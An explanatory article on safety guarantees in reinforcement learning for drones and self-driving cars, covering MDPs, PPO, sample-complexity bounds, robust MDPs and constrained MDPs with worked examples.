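# Provable reinforcement learning for safety-critical autonomous systems: what theorems, benchmarks, trials and deployed fleets show

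## Reinforcement learning and what a safety guarantee says

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores, without anyone having to show it the right answer. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and at many video games, and engineers now use RL to train controllers for drones, walking robots and cars.

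In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced small physical drones against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss drone racing champion. Their learned pilot had trained only in simulation, and a motion-capture system supplied its position during the race. Its best time over three laps was 16.065 seconds, against Schaepper's 17.109. It finished all five one-on-one races, while Schaepper, who crashed repeatedly, covered 53% of the distance on average. The team also trained pilots alone on the track to minimize only lap time. These were slightly faster, but when four copies started together in simulation, they collided at the first gate with a probability of 85%.

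Results in driving are similarly mixed. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a simulated driver on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put it in a real car. It got through 63 staged encounters at junctions and roundabouts without a collision, but they still consider its overall collision rate too high for real traffic. So a learned controller can beat a champion and still not be safe enough to drive a car unsupervised. Trusting it to do so would require knowing what it will never do, and how certain that is.

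### How the learning works

A car on a side road approaches a junction without traffic lights. A second car is approaching on the main road, which has priority. The first car can slow down and let the second pass, or pull out ahead of it.

In RL, the *state* is the positions and speeds of both cars and the shape of the road at one instant. The *action* is what the first car does next, such as applying a steering angle and an acceleration, and is chosen ten times a second. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each step, small and positive for progress and large and negative for a crash. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. It may involve chance, in which case $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

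Two more ingredients complete the standard model of one decision-maker, the Markov decision process (MDP). Transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds away weighs about 0.37 times as much as a crash now, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The *value* of a state, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it, is the expected discounted total from there on. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$:

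$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi\,\right]$$

Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest value. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ makes that value an average over random outcomes.

It also penalises a crash rather than forbidding it. In the Tartu simulator, a car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and loses $C(1+0.1v)$ points if it hits another vehicle, where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $C$ is at most 1. When $C$ is 1, a car that collides at 10 metres per second loses 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. It also loses whatever it would have earned later, since the crash ends its run. Sisask and colleagues varied $C$ from car to car during training so that the simulated streets would contain both reckless and careful drivers.

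**Policy gradient methods** are the usual way to find a good policy when a neural network represents it. The computer runs the current policy for a while and records what happened. For each action it estimates the *advantage* $\hat{A}$, meaning how much better things turned out than the value of that state had predicted (a second network, the critic, supplies the prediction). It then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ along the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat{A}$, which makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so, and goes back to collect fresh data. Large adjustments can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, limits them. It takes the ratio $r$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

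$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If pulling out at the junction had probability 0.30 and went well, the objective offers nothing for pushing that probability above 0.36 in the same round. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that acting at random earned 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. Without clipping the average was −0.39, mostly because of one disastrous task. PPO trained both the racing drones and the Tartu drivers. The clip restrains how far a policy moves in one update. It puts no limit on what the car does at the junction.

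**Training in simulation** is close to unavoidable, because reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of trials and the early ones end badly. For *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 360,000 times faster than real time. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The same network controlled every car, bicycle and pedestrian, so the policy practised against copies of itself, a method called self-play. In simulation, the finished policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. How well it would perform on a road depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's behaviour in its training simulator and on the real machine. A similar gap can exist between two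 simulators. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, until Sisask and colleagues trained them with steering and acceleration commands that came out up to 10% too strong or too weak.

### What practical autonomy demands

The junction differs from a board game because another driver is also making decisions, some limits must hold whatever the car might gain by breaking them, and someone must be able to give a guarantee before the car goes out. A guarantee is a proved statement about the policy or the learning algorithm that is valid under listed assumptions.

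An MDP has only one decision-maker, so it has to treat the other driver as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities of braking or not. That works as long as the other driver behaves as in training. When Geles and colleagues trained four drone pilots together, the four avoided one another almost perfectly. When copies of any one of those pilots raced each other, race completion fell to about 60%, because each pilot had adapted to the particular pilots it trained with.

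In each of the 63 Tartu encounters, the two cars would have collided had both kept their speed. None of the encounters ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, against the traffic rules. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. This way of sharing the junction works when both cars run the same network, but a human driver who expects priority may not brake. Some human data may help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) added 30 minutes of human demonstrations to self-play on 100 maps, which cut the rate of at-fault collisions with rule-driven simulated traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%. Three hours of demonstrations helped less, with a rate of 21.8%. Markov games, which give each driver its own reward, have their own body of theorems.

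The Tartu drivers illustrate why a penalty is a poor substitute for a limit. The simulator penalised any car that crossed a red stop line, but the line spanned only the incoming lane, and the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to drive round it. Sisask and colleagues attributed about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this behaviour. A constrained MDP tracks violations separately from reward and limits each kind, so a policy can't offset them by making more progress. It would not have helped here, because a constraint based on the same short line would also miss cars that drove round it.

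A guarantee is the hardest demand to meet, and the figure of 17.5 years between incidents does not meet it because it was measured in only one simulator. Companies already use RL without such a proof. Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, uses RL among other techniques, but a separate onboard layer checks every trajectory the driving system proposes, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

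Two doctoral dissertations from 2021 identified much the same gaps. Zheng (2021), in *Certifiable Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most RL algorithms don't guarantee that safety constraints will be respected, and that algorithms for several agents often ignore how the agents interact, so they aren't guaranteed to converge (settle down). One of Zheng's remedies, the Vertex Network, applies where engineers can calculate the set of safe actions beforehand and that set is convex (it has no dents). The neural network outputs only weights, and the action is the weighted average of the set's corners. This average always lies within the set, so the action is safe both before and after training.

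Zhang's (2021) dissertation, *Reinforcement learning for multi-agent and robust control systems*, covers teams of agents that communicate only with their neighbours, and robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to withstand disturbances. For the teams, Zhang proved convergence when the learned functions are linear in a set of features. For robust control with linear dynamics, Zhang proved that policy gradient methods reach the best controller. Two of these methods also preserve a certain level of robustness at every step of the search, which Zhang calls "robustness-on-the-fly". Both authors' theorems depend on assumptions (linear dynamics, linear features, a safe set known in advance), few of which hold for a large neural network trained with PPO to negotiate junctions.

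### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

Since the assumptions and the small print carry so much of the weight, it helps to put the same questions to every guarantee:

1. Does it hold in every state, or on average?
2. Does it hold with certainty, or with probability $1-\delta$?
3. Does it hold during learning, or only afterwards?
4. Does it hold for the policy in use, or for an average of past policies?
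5. Under which model of the world does it hold?

A limit on average harm can permit a policy that always fails in a rare situation. Suppose a car may cause at most one collision per thousand crossings. A policy that always crashes at junctions behind a tall hedge, but drives perfectly everywhere else, meets that limit if such junctions make up one crossing in two thousand. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The most popular bounds the expected total cost of a run, which is the kind of limit this policy can meet. At the strict end, state-wise constraints require $c(s_h,a_h)\le\xi$ at every step $h$ with probability 1, where $c$ is the cost and $\xi$ the limit. An intermediate formulation limits the *expected* cost of each step, and is easy to misread because it applies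 at every step but still averages across runs.

Probability enters safety guarantees in two ways. A chance constraint requires the probability that the car enters an unsafe state at any point during a drive to stay below some threshold. In many learning theorems, $\delta$ instead limits the probability that the training data are so unlucky that the guarantee does not cover the learned policy. With $\delta = 0.05$, this may happen in up to one training run in twenty, and the engineer cannot tell from the theorem which runs are affected.

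Whether the limits must hold during learning depends on where the learning happens. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, separates methods that may break the limits in training, provided the final policy does not, from methods that keep every intermediate policy within them. The stricter methods are generally more conservative, since they can explore only part of the state space. A car that keeps learning in traffic needs these stricter methods, known as safe exploration, but the looser ones are enough for a car that learns in a simulator and whose policy is then frozen, because its crashes in training harm no one.

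Whether a guarantee covers the final policy or only a mixture of past policies matters for a surprising number of published results. A standard way to solve a constrained MDP, the primal-dual method, gives each cost a penalty weight, which it raises when the policy exceeds its limit and lowers when the policy is under it. This tends to make the policy swing back and forth. At the junction, it might alternate between always pulling out and always waiting. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual theorems cover only the mixture of all policies from the run, which an operator would deploy by picking one at random. The constraint then holds on average over the pick, but any single policy may break it badly. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) also stresses that people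 deploy a single policy. Newer theorems do cover the final policy, but often under awkward assumptions. Many require, for instance, that a run could begin in any state. Lu and colleagues proved convergence without that condition, and on a toy problem with two actions their method settled with no violation while an older one kept oscillating.

A safety guarantee also depends on its model of the world. A proof might show that a given gap in traffic is always long enough, assuming that oncoming cars keep to the speed limit. If a driver speeds, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. Other assumptions are less visible, such as a finite list of states, known transition probabilities, perfect sensing, or an opponent who does not adapt.

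*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) presents C-UCRL, an algorithm suited to cases like a Mars rover that knows how it moves but not which ground is dangerous. In each episode, C-UCRL first runs a baseline policy that its designers assume is safe, and estimates the cost of each action in each state. It adds a safety margin to every estimate, then computes the most rewarding policy that stays within the limits even at those higher costs. The paper proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy in use satisfies $C_i(\pi_t)\le d_i$ for every cost $i$ at all time steps $t$, where $d_i$ is the limit on cost $i$.

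This answer is strong in two ways, since it covers the learning period and the policy actually running. However, $C_i(\pi)$ is a long-run average, the cost per step if the policy ran forever, so "at all time steps" does not mean that the cost is limited in each state. The algorithm replaces each policy after a finite stretch, and the theorem does not bound even the cost of that stretch. The probability is hardly a weakness. By the paper's formula, with 100 state-action pairs, one cost and 10,000 steps of experience, cutting $\delta$ from 5% to 0.005% widens the safety margin by only about 9%. A very small $\delta$ is therefore not much of an achievement, and the model deserves more scrutiny than $\delta$ does.

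The analysis assumes a finite MDP with known transitions, and that the baseline run leaves at least one policy that meets the inflated limits. Knowing the transitions is a strong assumption at a junction, where they include what the other driver will do. Zheng's dissertation proves a lower bound showing that when the transitions are unknown, a learning algorithm in a constrained MDP cannot avoid some violation. Designers who want no violations during learning must use outside knowledge of the dynamics, from physics or earlier data, and any error in that knowledge affects the guarantee.

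## Theorems about a single decision-maker

RL theory is most complete for a single decision-maker with finitely many states and actions, no safety limits, and no aim other than a high expected total reward. For this setting, theorists know how much experience learning takes, up to constant factors. The amount is far too large for a vehicle, and much of the remaining theory is a search for assumptions that reduce it.

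### How much experience a finite MDP takes

A *generative model* is a simulator that can start in any state, try any action and return a random next state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a learner with such a simulator doesn't need to explore, because it can sample a rare state directly. In online RL, the learner would have to reach that state through its own actions, and in offline RL it would have only a fixed log of past data.

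The simplest algorithm tries every action in every state the same number of times and counts how often each next state follows. It then solves the resulting MDP as though these frequencies were the true probabilities. Its sample complexity, the number of interactions it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability, is of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

$S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. They multiply because, in a general finite MDP, data about one state-action pair give no information about another. In every state, the learned policy's value must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This tolerance is squared because the random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times the data. The term $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter,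 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it is also the largest possible value.

The power is a cube because the variances of the single steps must add up to the variance of the whole run, which can't exceed $100^2$. A cruder argument ignores this limit and gives a fourth power. With $n$ samples per pair, it takes the error at each step to be proportional to the largest value, 100, divided by $\sqrt n$. The errors of about 100 steps add up to a total proportional to $100^2/\sqrt n$, so $n$ has to grow as $100^4$. The limit on the variance means that the steps can't all be that noisy, which removes one factor of 100.

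Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave this rate for estimating the optimal *Q-function*, the value of taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally from then on. A policy based on slightly wrong Q-values can lose more than the error in those values, so the rate for finding a good policy needed a separate proof. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) proved it for part of the range of $\varepsilon$, and showed that the policy can be good even when there are too few data to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. Upper and lower bounds that match up to constants for every useful $\varepsilon$ were not proved until November 2026, in Zurek and Chen's *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. That paper also identified gaps in the proof of an earlier lower bound.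 Its own lower bound applies to algorithms that fix the number of samples for each state-action pair in advance.

Now take the junction, and describe it by six numbers: the distance from the junction, the speed and the heading of each of the two cars. With 20 bins for each number there are $20^6 = 6.4\times10^7$ states. With 10 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives

$$6.4\times10^7 \times 10 \times 10^6 = 6.4\times10^{14}$$

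samples. At ten decisions a second, that is two million years of driving. The description is also very coarse, since 20 bins over a 100-metre approach are five metres each, about the length of a car. A third car would add three more numbers and multiply the total by 8,000, to 16 billion years.

This calculation drops large constants and logarithmic factors. With the explicit ones that Zurek and Chen give, and $\delta=0.05$, the experience proved sufficient for the two-car junction is about 70 billion years, while the experience proved necessary for some MDPs of this size is about 600 years. Gigaflow simulates 9,500 years of driving in under ten days, so the lower bound alone would not rule out learning this task in a simulator. The figure of two million years is therefore not a forecast, but the formula is a more reliable guide to how the required experience grows.

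For safety, what matters most is how the required experience grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If a crash ends the run, it forfeits at most 100 in later reward. A policy within $\varepsilon=1$ of the best could then crash in one more run per hundred than the best policy does. Cutting this to one in a million requires $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 100 million times as much experience.

Judged by the five questions, the theorem is fairly strong. It holds from every starting state and for a single policy, and a smaller $\delta$ increases the bound only slightly, as with C-UCRL. But the value is still an average over random outcomes, and the theorem assumes an exact simulator and does not cover behavior during learning.

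### Linear systems

The lower bound comes from MDPs built so that experience in one state is useless in the others. Physical machines aren't like that: a car at 51 km/h responds to the steering wheel much as it does at 50. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the cleanest case in which such regularity helps. The state $x$ and the action $u$ are lists of numbers, and

$$x_{t+1}=Fx_t+Gu_t+\text{noise},\qquad \text{cost per step}=x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$$

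The matrices $F$ and $G$ describe the machine, while $Q$ and $R$ determine how heavily to penalize deviation from the target and use of the controls. The best controller is linear, $u=-Kx$. For six state variables and two controls, $K$ has 12 entries, whereas the finite MDP needed a separate decision in each of 64 million states.

Engineers who know $F$ and $G$ can compute the best $K$ directly. Policy gradient works without them, by adjusting $K$ after trial runs. This looks risky because the problem is not convex. Two controllers that each keep a system stable can even average to one that doesn't, and in general a search on such a landscape can get stuck at a poor solution. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that it doesn't get stuck here. Policy gradient reaches the global optimum, with a number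 of samples that grows only polynomially in the relevant properties of the problem. The key is an inequality called gradient domination,

$$C(K)-C(K^*)\le \mu\,\lVert\nabla C(K)\rVert^2$$

where $C$ is the total cost, $K^*$ the best controller and $\mu$ a constant. If the slope $\nabla C(K)$ is zero, the left side must be zero too, so the search can only come to rest at an optimal controller.

The search does need a starting controller that already stabilises the system, and a one-dimensional example makes the reason plain. Let $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$, so that without control any deviation grows by 10% a step, and let each step cost $x^2+u^2$. Under $u=-kx$, the total cost of a run that starts at $x=1$ is

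$$C(k)=\frac{1+k^2}{1-(1.1-k)^2}\qquad\text{for } 0.1<k<2.1$$

The cost has a single minimum of about 1.77, at $k\approx0.70$. Outside that range the deviation never dies out and the cost is infinite, so a search that begins with no control, at $k=0$, has no slope to follow. Training a drone this way therefore requires first designing a controller that keeps it in the air, much as C-UCRL needed a baseline policy that its designers assume is safe.

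A linear model is a fair approximation for keeping a car in its lane, where deviations are small, and *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the convergence result to nearly linear systems. A linear controller is unsuitable at the junction, where the right action is either to go or to wait, because a blend of the two leaves the car stopped halfway across. The convergence argument also does not carry over unchanged when a second controller with a different cost function acts on the same system.

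### Sharing experience between states

Neural networks also apply what they learn in one state to others, but without a simple formula for the dynamics. Theorists call this *function approximation*, in which an adjustable formula replaces the table of values. They have looked for conditions under which the amount of experience needed depends on the formula's complexity instead of the number of states.

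One such condition defines the *linear MDP*, also called the low-rank MDP. Someone supplies a feature map $\phi(s,a)$, which turns each state-action pair into $d$ numbers, such that

$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta,\qquad P(s'|s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$$

for some unknown $\theta$ and $\psi$. Every policy's Q-function is then linear in the same features, so each observation improves the estimates everywhere. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, list the best rates for algorithms that explore strategically, with runs of $T$ steps and total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A finite MDP takes about $TSA/\varepsilon^2$ steps and a linear one about $T^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$. For the two-car junction, with $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first formula again gives $6.4\times10^{14}$. With 100 features the second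 gives $10^{12}$, or about 3,200 years.

It is hard to find features that make both equations hold exactly, including for the other driver's behaviour. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) point out in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* that nobody has such feature maps for the tasks people care about.

RL needs a stronger assumption than that the set of candidate formulas contains the right one. That assumption is enough in supervised learning, where every example comes with its correct answer and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In RL, by contrast, suppose a combination lock has 3 actions and 50 steps, and exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward. There are $3^{50}$ possible locks and as many candidate Q-functions, and the logarithm of that number is only 55. But a wrong sequence earns nothing and rules out only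 itself, so a learner must try about half of all the sequences, or roughly $10^{25}$ steps, for an even chance of success. Requiring the optimal Q-function to be linear in $d$ known features is not enough either. For some such MDPs, the experience needed still grows exponentially in $d$ or in the length of the run, whichever is smaller.

Theorists have defined broader measures of complexity between these two extremes. The *eluder dimension* is the length of the longest sequence of examples in which the earlier ones never determine the next. It covers many classes of formula, but Conserva and colleagues note that it can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network. The decision-estimation coefficient applies to almost any decision problem, but nobody can compute it in practice. So for the kind of network that drives a car, the theory gives either no bound or one too large to be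 useful.

### When the simulator is wrong

So far the simulator has been exact. In a *robust MDP* it need not be. The designer replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal P$ containing many, and looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ V^{\pi,P}$$

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) describes the usual construction. For each state and action, it forms a set containing the simulator's predicted distribution and every distribution within distance $\rho$ of it. The algorithm then computes values normally, except that at each step it uses the lowest expected future value over this set.

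Suppose the oncoming car in the simulator brakes 90% of the time when the first car pulls out. Pulling out is worth 10 if it brakes and −50 if it doesn't, and waiting is worth 2 either way. The ordinary calculation gives pulling out a value of $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$, so the first car pulls out. Now let the true braking probability differ from the simulator's by up to 0.05. The worst-case value of pulling out is $0.85\times10-0.15\times50=1$, which is less than 2, so the first car waits.

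The guarantee applies only if the ball contains the true probabilities for every state and action the car will meet. Ganguly and Ghosh treat three distance measures, and two of them, the KL divergence and the chi-squared distance, use the ratio of each outcome's probability to its probability in the simulator. Under these two, an outcome that never happens in the simulator stays impossible however large $\rho$ is. If no simulated pedestrian ever steps out from behind a parked van, a guarantee based on either measure doesn't cover a real pedestrian who does.

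Total variation, the third measure, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It does allow outcomes that the simulator lacks, but it easily allows too much. With $\rho=0.05$, the worst case can move 5% of the probability to a crash at every step. Over ten seconds, or 100 decisions, the worst-case probability of a crash is then 99.4% whatever the car does, so good and bad policies get nearly the same result.

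These sets also exaggerate in another way. The usual theory assumes *rectangularity*, which means that the worst case may pick a different distribution for each state and action, without any need for the choices to fit together. A steady wind slows a drone on one side of a circuit and helps it on the other. A rectangular set that allows for this wind also includes a world in which the drone flies into a headwind all the way round. Theorists accept the exaggeration because without rectangularity finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. (Safety constraints bring further complications.)

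Robust MDPs are a sensible answer to the sim-to-real gap, but only if someone can choose $\rho$. The sample complexity theorems count samples from the simulator, but measuring how much the simulator differs from the road requires data from the road, no matter how many simulator samples are drawn.

### Comparing the bounds with practice

PPO and similar algorithms learn tasks that are far too hard according to worst-case theory. For a long time it was difficult to check whether any of the bounds predict which tasks these algorithms can learn, because the formulas contain quantities such as $S$ that nobody had counted for popular benchmarks. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) counted them in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. Their dataset, BRIDGE, tabulates every state and transition of 155 tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on the video games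 of the Procgen benchmark and 33 on small grid worlds. The tasks are deterministic, have up to tens of millions of states and last 10 to 200 steps.

On each task they trained PPO and DQN, an older algorithm whose network estimates the optimal Q-function, for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. They then compared the number of steps each algorithm had needed with the number each bound gave. For PPO the results were:

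| Bound | Formula | Rank correlation | Typical error (factor) | Accuracy in predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $T\lceil A^T/2\rceil$ | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Random coverage | $TL$ | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window | $T^2A^W$ | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Strategic exploration | $SAT$ | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | $T^2A^H$ | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

$L$ is the number of random runs needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state, and $W$ is how many steps ahead a learner must look at rewards to choose well. PPO solved 61% of the tasks, so always predicting success would score 61% in the last column, and the worst-case bound does hardly better. The strategic-exploration bound is close to the right size but ranks the tasks poorly. The effective horizon ranks them slightly better than DQN's own results do (0.81 against 0.77).

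The *effective horizon* $H$ grew out of the surprising finding that, in 104 of the 155 tasks, always choosing the action with the highest Q-value under a uniformly random policy is optimal. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51. GORP, a simple algorithm based on this finding, tries every sequence of $k$ actions from the current state, follows each with $m$ runs of random play, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average return. It then repeats this for the next step. In total, GORP takes $T^2A^km$ steps, or $T^2A^{H}$ with $H=k+\log_A m$. The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ for which GORP has an even chance of finding the optimal policy.

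In the combination lock, $H$ is about as long as the whole run. In the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, $H$ is at most 10.2. For that task, the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ steps and the effective-horizon bound is about 180 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Because $H$ depends on the rewards, it can also be used to estimate how much adding intermediate rewards will speed up learning, though the results there were weaker. Across 77 modified grid worlds, its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual change for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for predictions from the planning window.

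Laidlaw and colleagues tested the pattern on the same 155 tasks in which they found it, so evidence from later work matters. Their 2023 follow-up made the tasks random by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP solved 26 of these versions. A new algorithm, SQIRL, which explores at random and fits a neural network to the results, solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. SQIRL solved none of the tasks that both PPO and DQN failed. Its theorem requires only a learning method that predicts well on data like its training data, so it is one of the few results here that plausibly cover neural networks. The sample bound is still exponential in the effective horizon, and the team had to tune $k$ and $m$ for every task.

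Random play is a poor guide when a good route requires skill later on. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe a mountain race with two trails. On the ridge trail, one turn at a fork leads quickly to the finish and the other into a chasm. The forest trail gives a three-quarters chance of success whichever way the runner turns. A runner who turns at random has only a one-half chance on the ridge, so the forest looks better, although the ridge is best for anyone who knows the way. Driving in traffic probably resembles the ridge, since random steering soon ends in a crash whatever the car did first. Karwowski and Douglas also found a correlation of only 0.24 between this kind of short-sightedness and the effective horizon in 140 small random MDPs.

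*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies language models that write out solutions to problems, where outcomes are either right or wrong and actions have predictable results. It proves that a policy that always takes the step with the highest value under random play never enters a dead end. This works because a step has a positive value only if at least one correct ending can still be reached from it.

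Other measures based on random behaviour have done badly on robotic tasks. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested two measures of how scores vary across networks with random weights. One rated a two-joint robot arm as easier to control than a one-joint arm, and the other rated tasks with rare rewards as easier than the same tasks with frequent rewards. These results are a reason for caution about the effective horizon, but they don't refute it, because it uses random actions rather than networks with random weights.

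Conserva and colleagues challenge the effective horizon more directly. They trained DQN on variants of four simple games and tried to predict its losses during learning from the effective horizon, two older measures, the game and the type of input. A single linear model explained only 9% of the variation, though the paper doesn't define its effective-horizon variable, so the test is imperfect. Separate models for each type of input explained about 60% when the network received a list of numbers describing the state and 30% when it received images. The measures depend only on the underlying MDP, so they are identical for both kinds of input, but DQN did better with images in the two larger games and worse with them in the simplest grid world.

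## Theorems about safety constraints

The theorems so far concern a single total, the reward. Constrained MDPs add budgets for costs. Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph set out their theory for finite problems, and most of the field still uses its definition:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total reward from the start of a run, $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the same total for cost $i$, and $d_i$ is the budget for that cost.

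### A linear program and its prices

Averaging the parameters of two policies that each keep an expected total within its limit can produce a policy that breaks the limit. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small constrained MDP in which this happens.

A change of variables removes the difficulty. Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that a policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, reward and cost are then plain weighted sums of these frequencies, and the problem becomes a linear program:

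$$\max_{x\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le d_i$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a')\ \text{ for every } s$$

The last line, where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, ensures that the policy acts in a state only as often as it arrives there. Standard software solves such programs, and dividing $x(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in $s$ gives the probability of each action. But setting up the program requires the transition probabilities, and for the two-car junction it would have 640 million variables.

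The best policy may also have to be random. Suppose a delivery car has two policies, a fast one with reward 10 and cost 2 and a slow one with reward 6 and cost 0, and the budget for expected cost is 0.5. If the car drives fast with probability $p$, its expected cost is $2p$ and its expected reward is $6+4p$. The budget allows $p$ up to $1/4$, which gives an expected reward of 7. Always driving slowly is the only non-random choice within the budget, and its reward is 6.

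Most learning algorithms replace the budget with a price. With one cost, the *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge0$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary RL problem with reward $r-\lambda c$. In the example, the fast policy scores $10-1.5\lambda$ and the slow one $6+0.5\lambda$. For any $\lambda\ge 0$, the larger score is an upper limit on the reward of any policy within budget, because the penalty term never lowers such a policy's score below its reward. This limit is lowest at $\lambda=2$, where both policies score 7, which is also the best reward within the budget.

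Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (*Slater's condition*). Averaging two policies' discounted state-action frequencies gives the frequencies of some policy, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limits. Together with Slater's condition, this makes the two values equal even though the problem isn't convex in the policy itself. The result nearly carries over to neural networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, the frequencies are off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

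*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses a limit of weighted rewards: knowing the right multipliers does not always make constrained RL as easy as ordinary RL. In the delivery car example, the two policies tie at $\lambda=2$, and so does every mixture of them, including always driving fast. The multiplier alone therefore isn't enough to make the car drive fast only a quarter of the time.

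### Why the learner swings

The primal-dual method looks for the policy and the price together. Each round has three steps:

1. Improve the policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$ at the current price.
2. Measure the policy's expected cost.
3. Change the price to $\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

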